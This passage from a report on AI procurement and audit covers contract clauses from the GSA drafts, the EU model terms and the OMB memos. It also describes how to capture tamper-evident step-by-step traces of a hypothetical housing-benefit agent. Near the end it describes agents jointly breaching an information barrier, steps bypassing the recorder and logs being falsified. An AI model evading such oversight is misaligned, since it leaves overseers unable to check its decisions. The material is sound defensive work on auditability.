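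Under GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the text of that draft, a system that used "reasoning, retrieval, or agentic processes" had to summarise the steps between input and output. The summary had to appear in the output, the audit trail and, where there was one, the user interface. At a minimum it had to cover:

- processing actions and decision points;
- model routing decisions (which of several language models handled a request), with the reasons;
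- how the system retrieved data, with full attribution of sources, including direct links and relevant excerpts.

If the benefits agent had used the landlord's letter, the record would have had to include an excerpt from it, and the claimant could have seen whether the agent picked out the right paragraph. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act has no requirement this specific.

The wording has a weakness, though, because it requires the AI system itself to write the summary. A summary that omits the letter does not prove that the agent never opened it. A buyer should ask for entries that ordinary software writes as each step happens, and treat any summary only as a convenience for the reader.

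The draft also required the contractor to provide tools that the government could use to keep detailed records of processing. If an agency never switched the tools on, it would have had no records and no grounds for complaint against the contractor.

This draft would probably have covered an American city that bought the benefits agent through GSA's schedules. It defined "Government" as anyone entitled to buy through GSA under two sections of federal law, one of which lets state and local governments buy information technology from the schedules.

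On 17 June GSA published a revision in the Federal Register, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026, 91 FR 36559), and invited comments until 3 August. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) compared the two drafts in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, and Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the new protections for contractors. The revision kept the requirement to summarise steps. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association of software companies, objected that the June text still required summaries of intermediate actions, reasons for model routing and retrieval methods.

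| Subject | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any AI system | Language models that process government data, except in common commercial products or incidental uses |
| Intermediate steps | Summaries, routing decisions with reasons, sources with links and excerpts | Summaries, reasons for routing, retrieval methods |
| Supplier's own log | Each time a person sees government data | Processing activities, without the government data itself |
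| Companies down the chain | The contractor answers for them | The contractor passes terms on to four kinds of company, or obtains attestations |
| Trade secrets | No exception | No duty to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets |
| Export | Open formats such as JSON or XML, keeping the links between records | Open or standard formats, with the metadata needed to use them |
| End of the contract | Delete all government data and certify it | The same |

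The four kinds of company are the developer that trains the model, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that configures it and the provider that delivers the finished application.

GSA has since adopted the clause through a class deviation, an official departure from its own purchasing regulations. It announced the final version on 28 September, according to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Government Contracts, and the clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that a deviation works as policy until GSA rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking, which has no date yet. Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts.

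*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (October 2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that the adopted clause expressly covers agentic systems and overrides conflicting terms of service. The override matters for records because a supplier's standard terms may allow it to delete its logs after a few weeks. Wiley's account of the changes since June covers bias, open models, liability and subcontractors but does not mention the step summaries. A buyer who wants to cite the adopted clause as a precedent for step summaries should first check the paragraph on them in GSA's memo.

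The adopted clause also makes it less certain who owns a trace. Both drafts counted logs as government data unless they were purely technical, like processing times. The final definition also excludes "technical system-level generated information", and an integrator could argue that this includes traces. The city could reply that a trace is "government usage context", another newly defined term. It covers records that exist because the government used the system and that reveal how the government works, as a record of how a city assesses rent surely does. A contract that names traces as the city's property avoids this dispute.

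Neither draft set a specific payment for a missing record. Both made the contractor liable for the costs of decommissioning a system after termination, but only if the contractor had breached the "unbiased AI principles", rules against ideological bias that follow from an executive order of July 2025. An agency that never received a trace would have had to rely on its general contract remedies.

### Other model terms

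Two OMB memoranda also govern what federal agencies put in AI contracts. M-25-22 (April 2025), which covers AI purchases in general, requires terms on who owns data and on moving it to another supplier. It also forbids suppliers to train commercial models on an agency's non-public data without explicit consent. M-26-04 (December 2025), which carries out the executive order on bias, requires agencies that buy a language model to obtain an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or system, guidance for users and a way for users to report bad outputs. These requirements concern the product, so an agency could comply with both memoranda and still be unable to show what the benefits agent did on one claim.

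A group of European public buyers supported by the European Commission has published model contractual clauses for AI, which it updated in 2025 to match the AI Act. They come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version makes the Act's logging duty a contractual obligation to the buyer, who can then sue over a missing log without waiting for a regulator. Unlike the American drafts, it also requires the supplier to help the buyer explain an individual result to the person affected, including the main factors behind it.

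However, the European clauses define logging in much the same general terms as Article 12, so the integrator that logs three entries per claim could sign them without logging more. They also leave payment to the main contract, so a city that attaches them to an ordinary software agreement may have a right to the logs but have to pay an hourly rate to get them.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model AI clauses for Commonwealth buyers, covering both sellers that use AI to deliver a service and AI systems built for the buyer. The UK government's Model Services Contract, for large outsourcing deals, has schedules on records, audits and exit. These schedules predate AI agents and do not describe a trace, but a British buyer could attach a list of required fields to them without creating a new contract mechanism.

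| Model terms | Record of each run | Help with a single decision | Price of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA, June draft | Summaries of steps | Audit records | No added costs that materially impair retrieval |
| EU clauses, high-risk version | Automatic logs, content not fixed | Supplier helps to explain the result | Left to the main contract |
| M-25-22 | None specified | None specified | General advice on transparent pricing |
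| M-26-04 | None specified | Users can report bad outputs | None specified |

Of these, only the June draft deals with the Post Office's problem. It barred extra costs that would materially impair the government's ability to retrieve its data. In *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of firms that sell to the federal government, called this commercially unreasonable because contractors could not recover the legitimate cost of non-standard exports. The association has a point if the agency demands a custom format after the contract is signed. If the tender specifies the format, bidders can include the cost in their price.

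### The objection that integrators cannot compel developers

Most contractors do not build the language models they use. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued that these contractors lack the technical access and bargaining power to make a developer comply. Large developers do not accept conditions from a customer's customer or sign statements for individual contracts. The Business Software Alliance called the requirement a "flow up" because a small firm would have to impose the terms on a much larger one. It also cited a letter in which three senators complained that the clause exposed prime contractors to liability for AI subcontractors.

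The complaint is accurate about the market, but it matters less for traces than for most of the clause. The integrator's own software writes each of the benefits agent's 12 requests to the language model and receives each answer, so the integrator can save both and needs only the model version from the developer. The same software starts the 18 tool calls and the 8 retrievals, but the integrator cannot see the work that another company's agent does in the two hand-offs.

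Flow-down, which means passing contract terms on to a supplier's own suppliers, is therefore essential for about two steps in 40. The subcontractor in those steps is likely to be something like a translation firm, which may want the business enough to agree to the terms. The association itself accepts that a contractor can document its retrieval system, its own instructions to the model and samples of the output.

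An integrator can choose its model developer even if it cannot compel that developer to cooperate. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement asked for a safe harbour so that a contractor would not be in breach when a model provider refused to cooperate. A blanket exemption would leave integrators with little reason to prefer a developer that reports its version numbers. It would be fairer to require bidders to list in the tender what each supplier will not provide. The city could then compare and price those gaps, and could not later object to one it had accepted.

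The association also proposed that GSA negotiate terms directly with the leading model developers and publish a list of those that agree. That seems right, because a developer that ignores one housing department may listen to a national purchasing body. Cities could do something similar by buying jointly.

### Attestations and refused terms

Under the June draft, a contractor that could not pass the terms on to a supplier could instead obtain an attestation, a statement by an authorised person at the supplier that the supplier had implemented the requirements. Letson and colleagues saw this as a practical alternative but warned that it relies heavily on the accuracy of the supplier's statement. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wanted to go further and accept general security certificates and published terms of service.

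Attestations suit conditions that stay the same from case to case, such as a promise to serve one fixed version of a model or not to train on claimants' letters. They cannot replace a trace, because a signed statement that a translation firm keeps good logs does not include the translation itself. A general security certificate is even less relevant to a disputed claim.

The clearest case of refused terms involved the developers of open models. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), which represents government contractors, told GSA that it was unworkable to pass duties on to the developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small software companies, asked GSA to exempt open-source developers that do not host a service.

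They were right, and the buyer loses no records through the exemption, because when the integrator runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the publisher never sees a claim and has no log to hand over. Will quotes Bruce Andrews of Nvidia, who put the principle well: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

GSA largely accepted this. Under the adopted clause, the contractor must pass the terms down only to subcontractors that handle government data, and it must use "best efforts" to vet them. For the benefits agent, those subcontractors would include the cloud host, the translation firm and a developer that runs a closed model as a service. The contractor shows compliance by producing the flow-down terms, attestations and a record of its checks.

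Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology calls the final text a significant improvement on the drafts (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, also sees many improvements but expects several parts of the text to keep technology companies out of the market.

### Logging every use, and every change

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement called the June draft's logging duty operationally unworkable where a contractor's staff use a chatbot as a general aid, because every employee would have to log every use. The objection is convincing for a consultant who asks a chatbot to tidy up a paragraph, but it does not apply to the benefits agent, because the software writes the log automatically. The adopted clause mostly removes the problem by excluding AI that a contractor uses internally and does not deliver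 to the government, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise.

The Business Software Alliance made a better argument about automatic logs. It feared that agencies would demand logging systems that are not on the market or not technically feasible, and that the logs would create new risks of exposing data. Storage, at least, costs little. If each entry is five kilobytes and refers to documents without copying them, the 800,000 steps in a year come to four gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The exposure risk is real and depends on who can read the entries.

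Requiring notice of changes caused similar problems. The June draft required 30 days' notice before a planned material change, defined as any modification that "could affect" trustworthiness, security or operational integrity. The Association for Competitive Technology replied that modern systems change many times a day and that any change could affect these qualities. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement added that a contractor may not know about a change to someone else's model unless the developer publishes release notes.

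The adopted clause requires notice within seven calendar days of a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or degrades performance. At 80 claims a working day, the benefits agent would process about 400 claims with the worse model in that week. Notice helps the city decide whether to suspend the system, but the city needs the version number in every trace to find those claims afterwards.

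### Where trade secrets begin

Developers and integrators have legitimate secrets, so the June draft sensibly added an exception for source code, model weights and trade secrets. But it is unclear which parts of an agent count as trade secrets. An integrator's most valuable asset may be its instructions to the model, and the Business Software Alliance also wanted to keep proprietary reasoning, model mechanics and routing logic out of the logs.

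A workable approach is to distinguish what happened on a claim from the rules that produced it. The trace should show that a small, cheap model read the landlord's letter at step 17, but the integrator's formula for deciding when to use that model can stay secret. The March draft's "rationale" for each routing decision falls between the two, and a short reason code, such as "document under two pages", would usually be enough.

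The buyer can concede the model's private chain of reasoning more easily than suppliers may expect, since it is weak evidence of why the model acted as it did. The buyer has more reason to insist on the instructions, because if they include a sentence telling the agent to ignore letters older than six months, the claimant's case may depend on it. The contract could let the integrator mark the instructions as confidential and show them only to the city, an auditor or a tribunal.

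### A log that must not contain data

The June draft placed two requirements on the supplier that were hard to reconcile. Its rules for preventing people from viewing government data required audit logs to track processing "without capturing or displaying actual Government Data". Elsewhere, it required tools for detailed records of processing, and summaries of the steps.

Read literally, the draft's logging rule prohibits any entry that links the agent's steps to a claim. The rule bars logs from capturing government data, which the draft defined to include metadata and logs as well as what the government submits and what the model produces. The log therefore could not record that the agent retrieved document 5 for claim HB-20931. It could still contain processing times and token counts (a measure of how much text the model handled).

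GSA presumably wanted to stop a supplier's engineers from reading sensitive files. The Business Software Alliance suggested wording that would serve this purpose better than a ban on content. Suppliers would keep government-accessible logs separate, and only authorised government users could see the data in them, except for necessary support, security work or incident response.

The city can meet both aims with two records. The integrator's operating log contains a random run number, times, component names and error codes, and its engineers can use it freely to fix faults. The trace, which contains the inputs and outputs or references to them, goes into storage the city controls. Only the city keeps the table that matches run numbers to claim numbers. An engineer can then see that run 004417 failed at step 12 without learning whose rent it concerned.

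The hashes in the operating log show whether a document has changed, but they can also reveal short values. A monthly income has only a few thousand plausible values, so anyone could hash them all and look for the match. A long letter can't be recovered this way. The integrator should leave short values out of the log or mix in a secret random string before hashing them.

### Deletion before the appeal

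Both drafts required the contractor to delete all government data, including copies and backups, when the contract ended and to certify the deletion. Deletion prevents claimants' payslips from staying on a former supplier's servers for years, but it can also destroy the only trace of a decision that someone is about to challenge.

Suppose the city's contract ends on 31 March and the agent recommends a refusal on 20 March. The claimant appeals in April and the tribunal hears the case in November. An integrator that promptly obeys the clause will have deleted the trace before the city receives the appeal. The drafts required contractors to preserve logs for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data, but a wrong refusal is not normally one. Even if someone treated it as one, the 90 days would run out on 18 June, before the hearing.

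Suppliers objected to the same provision for different reasons. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement pointed out that cloud services keep backups on fixed cycles, that a contractor cannot force a cloud company to purge them early, and that courts and regulators may forbid deletion. It proposed letting backups expire on their normal schedule and allowing retention where the law requires it, with notice to the government. The Business Software Alliance added that FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services, has its own log retention requirements, and that logs often mix entries from many customers.

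The drafts contained most of what a careful agency needs. The government could instruct the contractor in writing not to delete data, and it could export its data in a usable format before deletion. But neither draft made deletion wait for a successful export, so preserving the evidence depended on an official remembering to send the instruction in time. It is safer to export the data, test the export, release any holds and only then delete.

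### Sample clauses for the benefits agent

The city could add the following clauses to its contract with the integrator. Schedule A would list the fields to log, and Schedule B would list the retention periods. The deadlines are starting points for negotiation.

1. Content. The Supplier shall record every step of every run when the step happens, with the fields in Schedule A. A summary that a language model writes does not satisfy this clause.
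2. Ownership and disclosure. The traces belong to the City. The City may disclose a trace to the claimant concerned, a court or tribunal, an auditor or a regulator.
3. Format. The Supplier shall deliver traces in JSON, with a written description of every field, so that the City can read them without the Supplier's software.
4. Access time. The Supplier shall copy each day's traces to storage that the City controls by 6 a.m. the next day. If a trace is missing, the Supplier shall deliver it within two working days of a request or explain in writing why it does not exist.
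5. Price. The service charge includes everything in these clauses. The Supplier shall not limit the number of requests or charge for them individually.
6. Incident holds. When the City gives notice of a hold, the Supplier shall within one working day stop the deletion of all records about the claims, dates or versions in the notice, and instruct its subcontractors to do the same. The hold lasts until the City releases it in writing and overrides every duty to delete, except where the law requires deletion.
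7. Subcontractors. The Supplier shall pass clauses 1, 4 and 6 on to every subcontractor that handles claim data. It shall list in its tender any subcontractor that refuses, the records that will be missing as a result, and any attestation it has obtained instead.
8. Trade secrets. The Supplier need not disclose source code, model weights or its rules for choosing between models. It shall disclose the inputs, outputs and versions used in each run, and may mark its instructions to the model as confidential.
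9. Hand-over at exit. The Supplier shall deliver a complete export 60 days before the contract ends and an update on the last day. The City shall test the export within 30 days of the update by reconstructing 20 decisions of its choice. The Supplier shall delete its copies within 30 days after the City confirms the test in writing, except records under a hold, and shall certify the deletion.
10. Missing traces. If the Supplier cannot deliver the trace of a contested decision, it shall pay the City's reasonable costs of deciding the claim again.
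11. Precedence. These clauses override the Supplier's standard terms and those of its subcontractors, so far as the Supplier can agree to this on their behalf.

Clause 4 gives the city most of its protection. If the city receives a copy every night, it does not have to ask the integrator for evidence that may embarrass it, and a bankruptcy or fee dispute cannot cut off the city's access to past decisions. The holds then matter mainly for records the nightly copy leaves out, such as server logs and the model developer's own records, which may be deleted quickly. If the developer deletes its logs after 30 days and claimants have a month to appeal, a hold placed after the appeal will usually be too late, so the integrator has to save the inputs and outputs when the system makes each decision.

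Bidders will probably resist clause 10 more than any other. The city could offer to cap the total payments per year, but it should keep some payment for each missing trace. Without one, reporting that the trace has been lost would be the cheapest response to a difficult request. The clause also gives the integrator a reason to check its logging before a claimant's lawyer examines it.

Clause 2 addresses the risk that a supplier will use confidentiality terms to delay access to traces. The March draft barred the government from disclosing a contractor's confidential documentation unless a specific legal requirement obliged it to. With similar wording, a supplier could mark every trace "confidential" and delay giving a trace to a claimant who asked for it informally, before any tribunal had ordered its disclosure.

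The city also has to check the nightly copy, which could otherwise be empty for months without anyone noticing. A simple automatic check could compare the number of runs in the copy with the number of claims the agent handled that day, about 80, and alert a named official when they differ. Once a month, that official could pick five refusals and try to follow each one from the claim form to the recommendation. If the official has to call the integrator to understand the file, the field description required by clause 3 is not good enough, and the city can insist on a better one while it is still paying the integrator.

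## Capturing the trace of a multi-step agent

The sample contract requires the integrator to record every step of the benefits agent as it happens. The 40 steps run in several programs, some on other companies' servers, and each program normally writes only its own log. Before the first claim arrives, the integrator has to build a way to join those logs into one trace per claim.

### Linking the steps

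The recording starts when the agent's software picks up a claim and generates a unique number for the run, such as 004417, which it stores beside the claim number. The software sends the run number with every request, and every component that handles a request copies the number into its log entries. Trace Context, a web standard, defines a header for passing such numbers between services, so the integrator rarely has to invent a method. If a component drops the number, any steps it starts afterward will be missing from the trace.

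Every step also has its own number and records the number of its parent, the step that started it. If a model call triggers the retrieval of the landlord's letter, the model call is the parent and the retrieval is the child. Times are a poor substitute for these links because an agent may look up income and rent at the same time, and in a list sorted by time, one lookup would seem to have led to the other.

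Writing each entry in two parts, one before the call and one after, is safer because a single entry at the end would never be written if the tool crashed. If the rent calculator crashes halfway, the trace still shows that the step started and did not finish.

If run 004417 fails at step 12 and the software starts again, the new attempt should get a new run number and a pointer to the failed run. If both attempts share a number, the trace will contain 52 steps, perhaps with two income lookups that returned different figures.

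Many monitoring tools save only a sample of traces, perhaps one in ten, because engineers can find a slow component without seeing every run. At that rate, 18,000 of the year's 20,000 claims would have no trace. The city should check that the integrator has switched sampling off.

### Saving the contents of a step

Some fields in the city's specification are harder to capture than they look. The integrator writes its instructions to the model as a template, with gaps that the software fills from the claim. The trace needs to include the final text of each request, because the template's version number would not reveal a mistake in filling the gaps, such as using last year's income limit.

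Retrieved documents have to be kept as they were when the agent retrieved them. A hash can show whether a rent table has changed since then, but it can't be used to recover the old table, so someone has to keep every version. A lookup in an income register returns only a figure, which may later be corrected, so the trace should contain the figure itself.

A trace should record permissions in a separate field from data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two maps of a run, one showing who passed authority to whom and the other showing where information came from and could go. Suppose the benefits agent sends a letter to the translation agent and, by mistake, also passes on its access to the income register. The mistake would appear only in the record of permissions, because the record of data would show just a letter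 going out and a translation coming back.

The officer works in the city's case system, so that system must also write entries with the run number. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes an event format whose approval field holds the approver's identity, the time and the prompt the approver saw. The prompt is easy to forget, but it is needed to show what the officer approved. If the screen showed "refuse, income above the limit" but not that the income lookup had failed, the officer approved something different from what the trace describes.

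The format also separates the action the model proposed from the command that ran. The two can differ when the integrator's software corrects or blocks a request.

### PROV and OpenTelemetry

Two public vocabularies provide names for many of these fields. If an integrator invented its own names instead, the city would depend on that integrator to explain them.

PROV is a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for describing how a thing came to exist. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines its three building blocks. An entity is a thing, such as a letter or a rent figure. An activity is something that happens over a period of time, such as a calculation. An agent is anyone or anything that bears some responsibility, so the officer, the city and the software are all agents in this sense.

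Relations connect the building blocks. An activity *used* an entity, an entity *was generated by* an activity or *was derived from* another entity, and one agent *acted on behalf of* another. A plan can also be an entity, so the record can include the benefits agent's list of intended steps.

Moreau and Missier also warn that an activity can use something without its product deriving from it. If a painter mixes some paint that never reaches the canvas, the activity of painting used that paint, but the picture does not derive from it. This distinction matters for language models because a trace can show that the landlord's letter was in the text sent to the model without showing that the letter affected the answer.

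OpenTelemetry is an open-source project for collecting traces from running software. It calls each recorded operation a span. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* give standard names to the kinds of operation an agent performs. Under these conventions, the benefits agent's run would consist of 12 "chat" spans, 18 "execute_tool" spans, 8 "retrieval" spans and 2 "invoke_agent" spans.

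The conventions were written for engineers who monitor a service. By default, the software should not record instructions, inputs or outputs, because these are often large and sensitive. The table combines that document with OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

| What an investigator needs | Status in the conventions |
|---|---|
| Model that the software asked for | Required if available |
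| Model that actually answered | Recommended |
| Version of the agent | Required when available |
| Name of the tool | Recommended |
| Values sent to the tool, and its result | Opt-in |
| Instructions to the model | Opt-in |
| Text sent to the model, and its reply | Opt-in |
| Documents retrieved | Opt-in, with at least an identifier and a relevance score for each |
| Tools that the agent could have used | Opt-in, and not recommended by default |

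A supplier can therefore follow the conventions and still deliver a trace that omits the landlord's letter, so the city has to require the opt-in fields by name. It also has to add fields for the permission behind a call and for an officer's review, since neither the agent span nor the tool span has them.

Recording the requested model name and the responding model name in separate fields can reveal unannounced updates. If the integrator requests "model 4" and the developer's service reports that "model 4.1" produced the answer, the trace shows the update on the day it happens.

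OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems with sensitive data store the content elsewhere and put a reference in the span. This fits the split between the integrator's operating log and the trace in the city's storage.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still changing. Its *Generative AI semantic conventions* page now only redirects to a separate repository, and the software vendor TrueFoundry reported in August 2026 that the repository's contents were still in development. The contract should name a version, because otherwise the field names in the traces may change halfway through a year of claims.

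*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, lists things agents produce that both vocabularies capture only partly, including stored memories, reasons for calling a tool and messages between agents. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends PROV to prompts, responses and decisions, and comes with open-source software for collecting them. An integrator could collect spans in OpenTelemetry's format and convert them to PROV for the city. The conversion would have to add which step's output each step used, because a parent link shows only which step started another.

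### Six steps of one claim

The trace below covers steps 15 to 20 of run 004417, on claim HB-20931. The claim form gives the rent as €650 a month. The landlord raises it to €720 in a foreign-language letter.

| Step | Time | Started by | Component | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10:41:58 | Run | Main model 4.1 | Results of steps 1–14 | Request for document 5 |
| 16 | 10:42:04 | Step 15 | Document search, read-only access | Document 5 | Landlord's letter, hash 9c1e… |
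| 17 | 10:42:07 | Run | Small model 1.2 | Letter from step 16 | Request for a translation |
| 18 | 10:42:09 | Step 17 | Translation firm, call 88213 | Letter from step 16 | Translation, hash 41d0… |
| 19 | 10:42:21 | Run | Main model 4.1 | Results of steps 1–18 | Request to calculate with a rent of €650 |
| 20 | 10:42:26 | Step 19 | Rent calculator 2.3, rent table of 1 April | Rent of €650 | Eligible rent of €610 |

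The claimant suspected that the agent had ignored her letter. The trace shows that the agent fetched it, had it translated and gave the translation to the model, which then initiated a calculation using the old rent. She can now dispute one figure at one step. There may be a good reason for using the old rent, for instance if the increase starts only next month, but the table doesn't contain enough information to determine that.

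With OpenTelemetry's default settings, the trace would show step 16 as a successful search but not name a document, and step 20 as a successful call to the rent calculator but not include the rent. Nobody could tell from it that anything was wrong.

Separate fields also make a trace easier to search. In a test with invented incidents, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the one entry in which a safety rule had evaluated a dangerous command. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 entries, including the correct one. A search of the structured field returned only the correct entry. The researchers chose both the incidents and the queries, so the gap would probably be smaller with an experienced investigator and a better search tool.

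### How much there is to store

Model calls take up most of the space, because the software usually sends the instructions and the results of earlier steps again with each call. Suppose each of the 12 calls takes 80 kilobytes and each of the other 28 steps takes 10:

12 × 80 KB + 28 × 10 KB = 1,240 KB, or 1.24 MB per claim

For 20,000 claims, that comes to about 25 GB a year, roughly six times the 4 GB for entries that only refer to documents, but still cheap to store. Saving each piece of text once and referring to it afterwards would reduce the total considerably.

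### Showing that nobody changed the trace

The trace may stay in storage for years, and someone may later want to change an entry. For example, an employee of the integrator might change the rent at step 20 from €650 to €720 so that the calculation seems to have taken the letter into account.

A hash chain exposes the change. The software computes a hash for each entry from its contents and the hash of the entry before it:

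hash 20 = H(hash 19, entry 20)

H is a standard hash function such as SHA-256. Entry 21 contains hash 20, entry 22 contains hash 21, and so on. Anyone who recomputes hash 20 after the change will get a different value from the one in entry 21.

The employee could get round this by recomputing every later hash. Digital signatures make that harder, because the recording software signs each entry with a secret key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. But whoever holds the secret key can also sign the altered entries, and in this case the integrator holds it.

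The chain therefore needs an anchor, which is a copy of its latest hash held by someone who could not have helped alter the trace. The nightly copy in the sample contract protects the city against the integrator, but it does not protect the claimant against the city, which has its own reasons to prefer a tidy trace. The city could easily fix this by printing the run's final hash on the decision letter. A claimant who keeps the letter could then prove a mismatch if either the city or the integrator altered the trace.

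Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these layers on a log of 10,000 events by altering or deleting entries at ten positions. The chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed both changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. A short test in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) found the same gap because that log did not record the chain's expected length. For the benefits agent, a closing entry with the number of steps would fill the gap, provided the city receives it promptly.

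The researchers closed this gap with a Merkle tree. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash represents the whole batch. With the tree, the checks detected every edit and deletion, but they could not detect a fork, in which the operator keeps two consistent versions of the log and shows a different one to each party. Only an outside anchor exposed the fork, and it did so in all ten attempts.

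A Merkle tree also lets a tribunal check one claim's entry without seeing anyone else's. The proof consists of the few hashes that connect the entry to the top of the tree. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, measured this proof at 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 entries.

Bindschaedler and colleagues used a public blockchain as the anchor. Anchoring the benefits agent's 800,000 steps would cost about $18 a year at their projected fees. They acknowledge that a timestamping service may be simpler when the parties can agree on one in advance, as a city and its contractor can.

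### Entries that are false or missing from the start

All these methods protect an entry only after the software has written it. If the document search returns a blank page and the software records "document 5 retrieved", the hashes and signatures will still be valid even though the entry is wrong. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) notes that a valid signature in its own format shows who produced a statement and that nobody has altered it, but not that the statement is true or complete. Zhang also acknowledges that the system offers no defence against an administrator with full control of the computer.

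The best way to catch a false entry is to compare it with a record that someone else wrote. The income register logs its own lookups, and the translation firm has its own record of call 88213. If the trace contains a lookup that the register does not, one of them is wrong. The city could check a few dozen claims a month this way.

Missing entries are more common than false ones, since a dropped connection or a full disk is enough. Even a small rate of loss adds up over a long run. Suppose the software fully records each step 99.5% of the time and the failures are independent. The chance that a 40-step run is complete is

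0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 0.82

About 18% of runs, or some 3,600 claims a year, would have at least one gap in the trace. If claimants contest 2% of decisions, about 73 of the 400 contested claims would have an incomplete trace. With the same recorder, 95% of ten-step runs would have complete traces. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) reports runs ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. At 1,000 steps, fewer than 1% of traces would be complete.

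For 99% of 40-step runs to have complete traces, the software would have to record 99.975% of steps, missing only about one in 4,000. A contract that promises "99.5% logging" should therefore state whether the figure refers to steps or runs.

In practice, failures tend to cluster. A rate of 0.5% means 4,000 lost steps a year. If one long outage caused all of these losses, it could leave just 100 claims with no trace, and the city would know which ones to decide again. Scattered gaps affect far more claims and are harder to notice.

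Numbering the steps in order makes a missing entry easy to spot. The software can then hold back the recommendation until all the entries have arrived, and run the claim again if one is lost. This is practical for housing benefit, where a delay of a few minutes harms nobody. The integrator must also keep the incomplete run, because the second run may produce a different recommendation, and a supplier that could discard runs could choose which recommendation to keep.

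Holding back the recommendation does not help if a step bypasses the recorder and never gets a number. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that, because of this, their system cannot guarantee completeness. The integrator can reduce the risk by sending every call through one gateway that the agent cannot switch off, and by giving only that gateway the access keys for the tools.

### Records in several companies

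At step 18, the city's trace has one line for the translation. The translation firm's agent may have taken ten steps to produce that translation, using another company's model, and those steps are in the firm's own log. Solozobov calls this evidence fragmentation. The firm can link its log to the city's trace only if it stores the run number it receives from the city. Even formats made for agents do not always require this. For example, the parent session field is optional in Kainan and Hershman's session log.

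Bindschaedler and colleagues go further with a delegation field that contains the identity of the agent that requested the work, the hash of that request in the agent's log and the limits of the authority it passed on. With this field, the firm could not later attach its ten steps to a different request without someone noticing.

A complete set of records can still lack an entry that contains the decision. Suppose the translation agent leaves out the date on which the new rent starts. The model then treats the increase as uncertain and keeps the old figure, the calculator works correctly with that figure, and the final model call recommends refusal. Every component acted defensibly, and Solozobov calls this decision diffusion. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) likewise observe in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* that outcomes often emerge from interactions among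 models, tools, people and other agents.

Kaptein and colleagues give a harder example from finance. A bank keeps its advisers and its traders apart, with an agent on each side. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent. Neither agent breaks a rule by itself, but together they breach the barrier, and only someone who can read both traces will notice. A check in *ATI* catches a simple case of this kind. If one request reads private data from two offices, the check logs a warning but lets the request through.

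The companies' clocks may also disagree. The integrator's software sent the letter to the translation firm at 10:42:09, but suppose the firm's log has it arriving at 10:40:41, before the agent had fetched it. The firm's clock must be at least 88 seconds behind the integrator's. An investigator can work this out because the parent link shows the order of the steps, which is another reason to record the links and number the steps.

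Links do not help when the length of an interval matters. If the integrator's clock runs 90 seconds ahead of the city's, an officer who signs 11 seconds after the recommendation appears will seem to have signed 79 seconds before it. The city should require its contractors to synchronise their clocks with a common time source and to record the largest difference they find.

### What the model's supplier does not return

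For the 12 model calls, the trace depends on what the developer's service returns. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) takes one worked example from each of six common trace formats and checks which of seven facts an investigator could recover: the inputs, the policy that applied, the operator's identity, the agent's authorisation, the model's reasoning, the action and the resulting state.

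All six examples showed the action, and none showed the model's reasoning. The examples from Amazon and OpenAI scored highest, at 86%. The lowest score was 43%, for the OpenTelemetry example and the one for MCP, a protocol that connects models to tools. The examples were hand-made and Solozobov did the classification alone, so the ranking may not hold for real systems. The seven facts are still a useful checklist for a bidder's demonstration.

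A service may return only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave raw reasoning out of their format because it varies between suppliers, it raises privacy problems, and the supplier's contract may forbid customers to log it. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that nobody can in general rebuild the reasoning faithfully from the system's stored state.

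A city can accommodate both arguments by saving whatever the service returns and labelling it as the supplier's summary. The integrator can also instruct the agent to write a short reason with each request, such as "increase starts next month, current rent applies". The supplier has no grounds for withholding this text because it is ordinary output, though it may not give the real reason for the request.

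Some services offer to retain nothing after they respond to a call. This is good for claimants' privacy, but the integrator then has the only record of the call, and no one can check it against one kept by the developer.

Other services cause the opposite problem by keeping the conversation on the developer's servers, so the integrator sends only the newest message and a conversation number. If the integrator logs exactly what it sent, the record of step 19 will contain only that number and one sentence. Once the developer deletes the conversation, nobody can recover the model's full input. The integrator should send the full conversation every time or save its own copy.

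### Proposed formats and their tests

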